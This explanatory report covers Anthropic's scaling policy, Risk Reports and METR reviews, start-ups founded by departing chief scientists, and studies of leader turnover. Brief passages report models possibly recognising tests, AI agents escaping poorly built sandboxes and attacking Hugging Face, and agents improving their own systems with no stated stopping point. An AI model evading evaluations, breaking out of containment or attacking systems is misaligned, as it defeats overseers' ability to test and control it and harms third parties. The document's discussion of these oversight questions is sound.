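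Most of the decisions involve other people as well.

| Decision | Who decides | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a Risk Report and the plans based on it | Chief executive and officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous | Chief executive and officer, then the board and the Trust | |
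| Choosing outside reviewers | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The board gives advice |
| Changing the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and officer | The Trust gives advice |

Every three to six months, Anthropic writes a Risk Report assessing the dangers from its models and whether the benefits justify them. Kaplan and Amodei must both approve it, so either could presumably refuse, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. Because Amodei runs the company, Kaplan would need support from the board or the Trust to hold out for long.

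### From a promise to pause to a judgement about risk

Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Kaplan defended the change, telling Time magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone.

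Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay a model capable of automating AI research in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic has fallen short of their standard. Neither situation arises in a close race where safety practices vary between companies. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause anyway.

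The reasoning about competitors has the same weakness as Pachocki's case for staying at the frontier. The rewrite also changed the officer's job. He used to decide mainly whether a model had passed a threshold and whether the required safeguards were ready. He and Amodei now weigh risk against benefit, which leaves much more to their judgement.

### The threshold for automated research

The best-documented example of that judgement concerns recursive self-improvement. The policy has a threshold for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress in a way likely to speed it up further. In the policy's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

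Anthropic decided in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But it said the question was becoming harder to answer and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

On 8 July Anthropic clarified how the threshold applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed from 100 units a year to 50 without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at 100. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed until progress reached 200. The company explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, and a steady pace is not a sign of that. This reading is sensible, but it made the threshold harder to cross a week before the cut-off date for the next report.

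That report was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It ran to 186 pages and disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system more capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). The misalignment section based its argument on eight claims, the first being that the models were unlikely to be capable of much in secret. It then listed ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believed. Claude also reviewed the assessment.

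Under the policy, Amodei and the officer should have received the draft with comments from staff and any outside readers. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted final version, and staff can report a suspected breach to the officer or to an executive who does not report to him. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. It is unclear what objections the two men received or whether they disagreed with each other.

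Mowshowitz, a commentator often critical of Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports but was won over because the company disclosed alarming facts it could have kept quiet. The most important outside check came from the nonprofit evaluator METR. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", which appears to mean the test for a doubled pace.

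Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared this stock-market filing with the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before. The filing based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The safety document concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold. The two documents can both be right, since a company can expect a change that its current model has not yet produced. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but an earlier version of the filing had warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold.

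The distinction matters because Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no single model has, the rule may not apply. The officer's duties include settling such ambiguities.

### Should one person hold both posts?

The argument for combining the posts is stronger now that Anthropic judges a threshold partly by what it expects to happen. Kaplan helped invent the standard way of making such forecasts. A chief science officer also sees experimental results months before anyone outside, knows which training runs are coming, and can tell a real acceleration from a lucky result. An officer without a research job would depend on the researchers for nearly all of this, as the part-time directors on OpenAI's safety committee do. A chief science officer also has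 more seniority than most safety officers would. OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get its chips even with a chief scientist as co-leader, and a junior safety officer would probably do worse against a founder who wanted a model released.

Because Kaplan has both science and safety duties, he may be approving his own work. How much capability work he directs is not public, but a chief science officer who backs a new method will find it easier to believe that the result is safe. He also has a founder's financial interest in a company preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the business plan in the company's filing depends on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. Kaplan therefore helps judge the danger of something Anthropic has told investors it needs.

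The conflict is greater because the same person proposes new rules and then applies them. The change of July 2026 was one example, and another came in May 2025, when Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. Its reasons may well have been right both times, but outsiders can't tell whether the release schedule affected the timing. They would have less reason to wonder if the officer had no stake in the schedule.

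American rules deal with a similar problem at large banks by requiring the chief risk officer to report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. Anthropic could do something similar. Kaplan's expertise is a good reason to give him a large part in assessing the models, but someone else could question him and then give the final approval.

### The board, the Trust and the founders' votes

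Palazzolo listed seven directors in May 2026, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, but not Kaplan. Kaplan therefore lacks a board vote like the one Sutskever used against Altman, and the board can discuss his decisions without him.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose some of the other directors. It is a small group of outsiders whose special shares let them choose directors but give them no claim on profits. One of its appointees is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is used to an industry in which regulators can stop a product.

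In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust more influence over safety reviews. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company must brief it regularly. But it does not ordinarily approve releases, and it has had trouble keeping its members. The Information reported that the Trust was down to three people from its usual five after Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move directly from overseeing the company to working for its chief executive makes the Trust look less independent.

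The same report described a plan to give extra voting power to Anthropic's seven founders, who own relatively little of the company. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares and, together with employees, can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kaplan is one of the seven founders, so he belongs to the group that could override one of the main checks on him.

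OpenAI's staff had no formal vote in 2023 but could still defeat the directors by threatening to leave. Anthropic writes some of that power into its rules. This makes a sudden collapse like OpenAI's less likely, but also means the Trust probably could not force a long halt on founders and employees who opposed it. Outside shareholders would find it equally hard to make the founders hurry, which is the best safety argument for the extra votes.

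### METR's staff inside the company

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The METR staff cannot stop a release. Anthropic can require limited redactions to their reports but cannot veto them.

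These redactions can be substantial. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, a fair concern when the subject is automating research. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

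Readers must therefore trust METR's account of how it reached its conclusions. That is better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR has seen the evidence and has said publicly where it disagrees. Timing is a bigger weakness, because METR's review came out 16 weeks after the cut-off date for the models it covered, and Anthropic released stronger ones within days. Evaluators inside the company may be able to raise a concern before a release, but it matters only if someone with authority listens, which for model approvals means Amodei and the officer.

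### Who sets Anthropic's research priorities

Anthropic has explained much less than OpenAI about how it chooses its research. There is no known Anthropic equivalent of Chen's account of ranking 300 projects, and it is unclear whether Kaplan allocates compute, writes the roadmap or mainly advises. More is known about safety work, because the policy requires the company to publish a roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, and accepts that some will require sacrifices from other parts of the company. By April 2026 it had launched a planned set of ambitious security projects. As the officer for the policy, Kaplan has to ensure that it has enough resources, which gives him at least a formal reason to argue for people and chips.

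Amodei is the visible figure in Anthropic's largest decisions. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not do this alone. The six-week delay, which Amodei called "very substantial", came a month later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. So Mowshowitz was too pessimistic, though six weeks is short compared with the years of slower progress that Amodei's argument might require.

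Press accounts disagree about what Anthropic stopped. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported a delay to pretraining until at least January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a delay to pretraining holds back the next model for everyone, including Anthropic's researchers, whereas a company that only pauses releases can keep an unreleased model, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and use it to speed up its own research.

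*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as first steps towards the legislation Amodei wants. Kaplan's part in the decision is unknown. His best-known contribution to the debate that autumn was his technical reply to Pachocki on perplexity.

Team leads have some room to start their own work. In July 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, announced a new "AI psychiatry" team to investigate models' personas and motivations and how these lead to strange behaviour. His announcement shows that a researcher's interest can become a team with its own agenda, but not who approved the staff and chips or what the company turned down to provide them. Hiring is even weaker evidence of who sets direction. John Jumper's move from Google fits Amodei's long-standing hope that AI will cure diseases, but it could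 equally have been Kaplan's or Jumper's idea.

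## Companies founded by departing chief scientists

Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Jeff Dean each started a company after giving up a chief scientist's post. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. LeCun announced AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, as he was leaving Meta in November 2025. Dean launched Discovery Loop in August 2026, on the day he said he was leaving Google.

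| | SSI | AMI Labs | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | An undisclosed alternative to current training methods | World models | Automated experiments, starting with machine learning |
| Legal form | Ordinary for-profit company | Private company based in Paris | Delaware public benefit corporation |
| Money raised | About $8 billion | About $1 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Source of compute | Mainly Google's TPUs, now adding Nvidia systems | Unclear | Google Cloud |
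| Founder's post | Chief executive | Executive chairman | Chief executive |
| Results so far | Nothing public | No known product | Early results shared privately with a few companies |

### SSI's promise to release nothing

SSI began by promising to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They planned to advance safety and capability along a single technical path, without frequent releases or competing for benchmark rankings, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). At OpenAI, Sutskever's alignment team had to ask other executives for chips that ChatGPT also needed. SSI has no users to serve with its chips, and safety and capability research don't have to compete for them if the two are one programme.

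When Sutskever left OpenAI, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). A month later, he founded a competitor with "safe" in its name and no products, which suggests that he was less confident than he said.

SSI also gave Sutskever the control over budgets that he had lacked at OpenAI. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, and Gross then left to join Meta. Sutskever became chief executive and wrote in a letter to staff and investors, published on SSI's *Updates* (2025) page, that "the technical team continues to report to me". He therefore controls both research and budgets, and it is unclear whether anyone on SSI's board could overrule him.

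Ilya Sutskever has said little about the research at his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought more data and chips would still improve models but not transform them, so the field needed new ideas again. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who masters every standard technique by practising competitive programming for 10,000 hours, but will probably have a less successful career than a talented student who practised for only 100. He said SSI was working on this problem but would not explain how.

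SSI has released no model, product or paper. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in the company, said that its first model would come out that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of its investors, then said he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described a system that updates its own parameters as it reads, which would be a form of the continual learning that Jerry Tworek wanted to study at OpenAI. No launch followed, and nobody has confirmed that Casado's model came from SSI. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) found nothing public by 25 November and estimated a 40% chance of the company releasing no model through 2028.

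### Can a small lab match a large one's research compute?

Patel asked Sutskever how SSI could compete with labs that had raised far more money. Sutskever replied that those labs use much of their compute to serve users, that a lab with products also has to spend research effort on product features, and that the remaining compute is divided among many projects. He said these demands make the difference in research compute much smaller than the fundraising totals suggest.

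The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern at OpenAI, where about half of all compute went to users in 2025 and final training runs took about a tenth of the research budget in 2024.

| Invented units of compute | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 40 |
| Serving users | 500 | 0 |
| Final training of released models | 50 | 0 |
| Preparing the next release and its features | 250 | 0 |
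| Left for exploratory research | 200 | 40 |
| Research directions | 20 | 2 |
| Compute for each direction | 10 | 20 |

The large lab starts with 25 times as much compute as the small one. Serving customers reduces its lead to 12.5 times, and work on its next release reduces it to five. If the large lab has ten times as many ideas to explore, and each lab divides its remaining compute equally among its ideas, the small lab has twice as much for each. It could give an unfashionable method the full-sized test that a low-ranked team at OpenAI might never get.

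However, most of that result comes from concentrating on two ideas, and much less from having no users. If a large lab spends half its compute on users, a small lab without users would need half as much total compute to match its research compute. With 40 units, the small lab would match the large one only if the large one spent 96% of its compute on users.

Patel objected that OpenAI was thought to spend more on experiments in a year than SSI had raised in total. Estimates support him, since SSI had raised $3 billion by then and Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on research compute in 2025 alone. Even if SSI had spent all its money on chips within a year, it would have spent a third as much.

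If one of the large lab's 20 ideas looks promising, its leaders can move all 200 exploratory units to that idea, or postpone a release and give it more. The small lab can never run a test larger than 40 units. Revenue from users also helps the large lab buy next year's chips, while the small lab must persuade investors to replace what it spends.

Sutskever's best reply was that researchers do not need the largest computer to show that a new idea works. He and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two GPUs, and "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, used eight. But he accepted that more compute helps a lab build the best system, especially if everyone is using the same approach.

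A small lab may have enough compute to find a good idea but need far more to turn it into a leading model, and SSI's history fits this distinction. "We have the compute," Sutskever wrote in July 2025. A year later SSI announced that Nvidia chips would increase its compute about tenfold, and Sutskever said in Nvidia's announcement (NVIDIA, 2026) that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He was again making the argument he had made at OpenAI in 2017, when he wanted a bigger cluster.

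Dean (2026) makes a similar claim in *Our Seed Round*, writing that Discovery Loop's 43 people already run experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". This is plausible if scale is measured per person. OpenAI's projected $9 billion, divided among a research staff of about 500, comes to $18 million each. If Discovery Loop spent its whole $1.2 billion on compute over two years, it would spend about $14 million a year per employee. But a large training run depends on total spending, which for Discovery Loop would be only $600 million a year.

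### AMI Labs and its separate chief executive

LeCun wanted to work on world models, which predict the consequences of actions, but his employer had committed itself to language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling language models a dead end at the RAISE technology summit in July 2026. His company, AMI Labs, is devoted to world models, so no product team can pass them over for something safer.

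AMI Labs also separates research from management. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, founded the medical software company Nabla and had earlier worked at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. LeCun is executive chairman and has said that he is too disorganised to be a chief executive. The split resembles his position at Meta after 2018, when he gave up running FAIR but kept his scientific role. But the chairman of an independent company normally leads the board that appoints its chief executive. LeCun would therefore be in a strong position to resist if LeBrun wanted to turn AMI Labs towards language models, though LeCun's voting power is not public.

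AMI Labs raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. LeBrun warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and might need years to produce commercial applications. He said it would publish papers and release much of its code, which would restore a freedom that FAIR's researchers had been losing. Its first announced partner was Nabla. Healthcare is a sensible place to begin because a system that can predict a treatment's effects would be more useful there than one that only writes fluently about the treatment, though it would also be much harder to test.

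The evidence so far does not show whether LeCun's approach is working. V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm while he was still at Meta, but AMI Labs has yet to show publicly that a much larger system of this kind can handle long or complicated tasks. LeCun expected the approach to take about a decade to mature, so the lack of a product after one year is weak evidence against it.

### Discovery Loop and automated experiments

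Dean founded Discovery Loop with three Google colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Its systems are meant to propose an experiment, write the code, run it, examine the result and use it to choose the next experiment. The company plans to start with machine-learning research, using the systems to improve its own models and software, and then move on to problems such as better medicines and cheaper solar power.

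A system for speeding up model training could, for example, test 1,000 changes to the training software overnight, keep the three that save the most time, and combine them the next day. This method works well because a computer can measure training time immediately. A new medicine may need years of trials in patients, and faster software would shorten only part of that work. The company limits its claim to learning loops "with measurable outcomes", which excludes many scientific decisions, including which question is worth asking.

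By 2 December, Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, or roughly 42 a day since its launch. Dean does not say how large the loops were or how many led to a lasting improvement. He also says his staff are at least ten times as productive per person as those he has seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he does not name. The company has built its own systems for storing files, scheduling work on its chips and managing changes to its code, which is impressive for less than four months, but outsiders cannot yet judge its research.

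At Google, Dean had complained that separate teams were splitting the company's chips and best people. Discovery Loop has one small team and controls when and where each experiment runs. Dean also wanted to make decisions that were not purely in a public company's financial interest. The new company's legal form addresses this, as it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the launch.

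Public benefit corporation status gives Dean and his fellow directors legal protection if they turn down a profitable contract, but it does not require them to turn one down. Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit, so a member of the public harmed by the company's technology could not sue on those grounds. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, and both still face strong pressure to grow.

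### Investors in place of managers

All three founders no longer have a manager who can send their staff to work on a chatbot, but they now depend on investors who want a return. Discovery Loop's position is the most awkward because Alphabet is an investor and Google supplies its cloud computing, as Axios reported at the launch. At Google, Dean's research competed for TPUs with products and cloud customers, and he is now one of those customers. A contract may protect his share better than an internal budget did, but Google also wants to automate AI research, so Discovery Loop could end up competing with its supplier. The size of Alphabet's stake and any rights that come with it are not public.

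Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the seed round, and Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, including LeCun, also invested. With this many investors, Alphabet will find it harder to dictate the research than if it had provided most of the money.

SSI depends more heavily on a single partner. Nvidia did not disclose how much it had invested, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times put the sum at $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026). SSI had raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, the 2025 round at a $32 billion valuation. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* attributes that valuation to the Financial Times. Together with Nvidia's investment, these rounds total $8 billion. The data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, which would make the total $12 billion, but the known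 rounds do not account for the additional $4 billion.

Nvidia looked at SSI's secret research before it invested, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's computing platforms. Nvidia had its own reasons to invest, since SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPUs. 余 (2026) argues in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that the investment pulled a prominent lab away from a competitor's hardware. SSI benefits when two chip suppliers want its business, though moving research code between chip types takes time.

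Investors may already be impatient. Globes reported that some were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but the report is weak evidence because in the same article Globes expected a launch that never came. Sutskever's behaviour is more informative, and shows that he has so far been able to ignore a kind of pressure that OpenAI's leaders could not. He refused Meta's offer, and he released nothing in August after one of his own investors had told the public to expect a model.

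That freedom lasts as long as the money does. If SSI had been spending a hypothetical $300 million a year on compute, ten times as much compute would cost $3 billion a year at the same price, and $5 billion would last 20 months. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the money would last longer, but SSI still has no revenue. If its method needs another tenfold increase in compute, Sutskever will have to convince investors again.

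Investors therefore constrain research differently from managers. OpenAI's executives could refuse requests from Sutskever's team every quarter. At SSI, about 15 months passed between the 2025 round and the Nvidia deal, and during that time nobody outside the company could move chips from one project to another. The founders gained more time to pursue an unpopular idea, but they risk the whole company running out of money if the idea fails. LeCun probably needs that time most, since his research is the furthest from earning money.

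### What the three companies have published on safety

SSI has published no alignment research, safety framework or test results. NVIDIA's announcement describes SSI's work as a new direction towards "powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence" but gives no method. Sutskever explained his thinking most fully in the interview with Patel, where he proposed building an AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He acknowledged that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, and that a system that cared about all of them equally might then not put people first.

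Secrecy keeps SSI from giving competitors a dangerous method, and withholding its models keeps criminals from using them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has made any progress on alignment. Sutskever himself gave a good argument against staying silent until the end. He told Patel that aircraft and software became safer because people used them, found faults and fixed them, and that the public needs to see powerful AI to understand it. He now expects even a direct route to superintelligence to involve gradual release, which weakens the company's founding promise, though for a sensible reason.

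SSI has few legal obligations on AI safety while it sells nothing. California requires a published safety framework only from frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so SSI is exempt however powerful its unreleased models become.

AMI Labs says it wants its systems to be controllable and safe, and LeCun hopes to achieve this with built-in safety rules, but the company has no known safety framework. He told Forlini (2026) in an October interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the summer's incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, did not worry him. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which labs test agents, and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them.

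LeCun is right that a better sandbox could have prevented the attack. But if Jakub Pachocki is right that OpenAI's agents acted against the spirit of their training, containment was only part of the problem, and AMI Labs will face the rest when its systems begin to plan and act. LeCun's confidence would be more persuasive if AMI Labs published tests in which a planning system obeyed its safety rules in an unfamiliar situation.

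Neither Discovery Loop's launch page nor Dean's December post mentions alignment, dangerous capabilities or limits on military use, although Dean publicly opposed autonomous weapons while at Google. The company is only four months old and has released no model, so the lack of a full safety framework is understandable. But it has chosen to begin with automated machine-learning research, which OpenAI and Anthropic treat as a source of serious risk. Dean writes that "we're starting to close the loop", meaning that the company's agents are beginning to improve the systems they run on, but he has not said what would make the company stop that process.

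## What studies show about the effect of changing research leaders

Comparing a lab's work before and after a change of chief scientist cannot show that the change caused any difference. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found signs of a broad fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, particularly steep at Google DeepMind. The fall followed Jeff Dean's appointment as Google's chief scientist in April 2023, but Google also merged its AI laboratories that month, the merged unit was becoming the home of the Gemini product, and competition gave the company a reason to keep its methods secret. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the product work and the competition help explain the fall.

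Research leaders also often leave after a lab has changed strategy. Yann LeCun left Meta more than two years after a product group took over the company's language models, and Google was already training Gemini 4 when Demis Hassabis stepped aside.

Luck can make a new leader look effective too. Suppose a lab's models are equally likely to be good or bad no matter who is in charge, and the lab replaces its research chief after every bad one. Half of the new chiefs will see an improvement with their first model, and none will see a decline.

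Comparing a lab that lost its chief scientist with similar labs that kept theirs helps isolate the effect of the departure. Suppose a lab publishes 40 safety papers in the year before its chief scientist leaves and 30 in the year after, a fall of 25%. If the similar labs went from 40 papers to 32, the departure explains a loss of at most two papers, or about 6% of the expected 32. But this assumes that the lab would have followed the same trend if its leader had stayed, which is doubtful if the leader left because of a new strategy. Economists have therefore studied leaders who died unexpectedly, since no company chose the timing.

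### What happens after a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research, at an average age of 57. They found 5,267 medical-school researchers who had co-written papers with these scientists, and matched nearly all of them to similar researchers whose eminent co-author was still alive. They then counted each researcher's papers by year, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

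Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star life scientist died, co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group. The effect grew over time, took three to four years to become statistically clear, and showed no sign of reversing. Interrupted projects cannot explain most of it, because the last joint paper had come out, on average, nine years before the death. Co-authors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost more output, but those whose star had links to grant panels did not lose more than others. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the stars had mainly provided ideas rather than access to money. Si and Wang (2026) also studied the deaths of eminent life scientists and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among intellectually close collaborators.

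A chief scientist with no staff or budget could therefore still matter to colleagues who work on the same problems. But many of the co-authors in the 2008 study had their own grants, which they kept when the star scientist died. A team at an AI lab can lose its chips when the leader who protected it leaves, and OpenAI closed the Superalignment team within days of Ilya Sutskever's departure. The effect on such a team could come much faster and be much larger than 8%.

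A chief scientist who resigns keeps working, unlike one who dies. Dean took three senior colleagues with him to Discovery Loop, and losing them could hurt Google more than losing his ideas. But Google's researchers can still learn from him if he publishes.

If the slow loss of ideas takes as long to appear in AI as in medicine, it would still be hard to detect. Sutskever left OpenAI about two and a half years ago, LeCun left Meta about a year ago, and Dean left Google about four months ago.

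### Whether a departure makes room for new ideas

The loss of a star scientist can also open a field to other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some suddenly and some after an illness. The study used software to group papers by topic, to include work by people who had never collaborated with the star, and compared each subfield with similar ones whose star had lived.

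Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield after the death, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written about 11 of every 100 papers before the death, so they published about 2.3 fewer and everyone else published about 7.7 more. The net gain is roughly five papers per hundred, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure that the total rose.

The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and most of the growth came from work that did not build on the star's. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over money or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Fewer also entered fields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to grants or publication.

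That last result is probably the most relevant to AI labs. An outsider to a biology subfield can apply to a public agency for a grant, but Jerry Tworek had to ask OpenAI's leaders for the chips to test his ideas on continual learning. A departure will open new directions inside such a lab only if the successor wants to fund them. Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, had also helped turn the lab towards scaling, so researchers with other approaches had little reason to expect more compute.

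The study warns against applying its results to "big science" such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams dominate. Frontier AI is closer to particle physics than to most medical research. Someone with an unpopular idea may have to leave and raise money for a new company, in which case the benefit will appear outside the lab that changed its leader.

### Do managers take a style with them?

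A chief scientist with line authority also makes the kinds of decisions that business economists study. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed just over 500 senior executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies. The sample covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999.

One study used a statistical model to predict a company's spending on research and development from its identity, its finances and the year. Adding the executives' identities raised the share of variation the model explained by 5 percentage points for research and development spending, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions. An executive's record at one company also predicted what happened at the next, and the changes generally appeared after the executive arrived, not in the three years before.

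Bertrand and Schoar did not present this as a causal effect, because companies do not choose executives at random. A board that has already decided to cut research may hire someone known for cutting it.

Their results were also mostly weaker when Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial "style"*. Jarosiewicz and Ross then assigned the managers at random to companies where they had never worked, and these invented careers produced "styles" about as strong as the real ones. In a model with hundreds of managers, an accidental run of high or low spending can apparently look like a personal habit. The 5-point figure for research spending is therefore poor evidence that a new research chief changes how much a company spends.

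In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) separated leaders' departures with outside causes, such as death, from those that might reflect the company's situation or the board's plans. Company policies changed no more than usual after departures with outside causes, but changed a great deal after the others, especially when the board had many possible replacements. This suggests that boards often pick a leader to carry out a change they expect. Fee and colleagues also concluded that managers do not transfer their styles from one employer to another.

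Meta's appointment of Alexandr Wang fits this explanation, because Mark Zuckerberg already wanted to rebuild the team. Another executive might have made different decisions, but Zuckerberg would probably have reorganised the lab anyway.

### Why an average effect near zero can mislead

Leaders can matter a great deal even if changing them makes no difference on average. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In the four days around a sudden death, the share price fell by an average of 1% after adjusting for market movements, too little to distinguish from chance. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%.

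The deaths of founders produced especially large reactions. These averaged a fall of 5.9% when the founder was in the youngest third of the chief executives, and a rise of 7% when the founder was in the oldest third.

These share-price reactions predicted which companies were more likely to fail. Over the next three years, the failure rate among the third of companies with the worst reactions was 8.5 percentage points higher than among similar firms, while the rate among the third with the best reactions was 5.7 points lower. Average profitability hardly changed, because improvements at some companies cancelled out declines at others.

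Earlier work had combined sudden deaths with deaths after an illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in operating performance when a death followed an illness, perhaps partly because the company had time to prepare. Chief scientists' departures usually come with some warning too. Sutskever had been absent from OpenAI for six months before he left, and LeCun had been an adviser for almost eight years.

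A chief executive has more power than a chief scientist, so the effects of replacing a chief scientist are probably smaller. The wide spread in effects still matters, because even a reliable average across many AI labs would not show whether Google was better or worse off without Dean. The share price cannot show this either, because Google announced Dean's departure and Hassabis's new job on the same day, and investors were also valuing its search and cloud businesses.

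### When many companies change direction together

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific papers to the 4,068 listed American companies whose employees had helped write them between 1980 and 2006. They found that companies in many industries moved away from science, with biotechnology a possible exception. A significant part of the trend came from new companies that published little, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly. Official figures also show that research's share of corporate research and development fell from 28% in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

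Investors appear to have wanted this, since share prices and takeover prices implied that a company's scientific work was becoming less valuable to its owners while its patents kept their value. Inventions still drew on science as much as before. Arora and colleagues discuss several possible reasons without testing them, including that large companies could more easily buy ideas from universities and start-ups.

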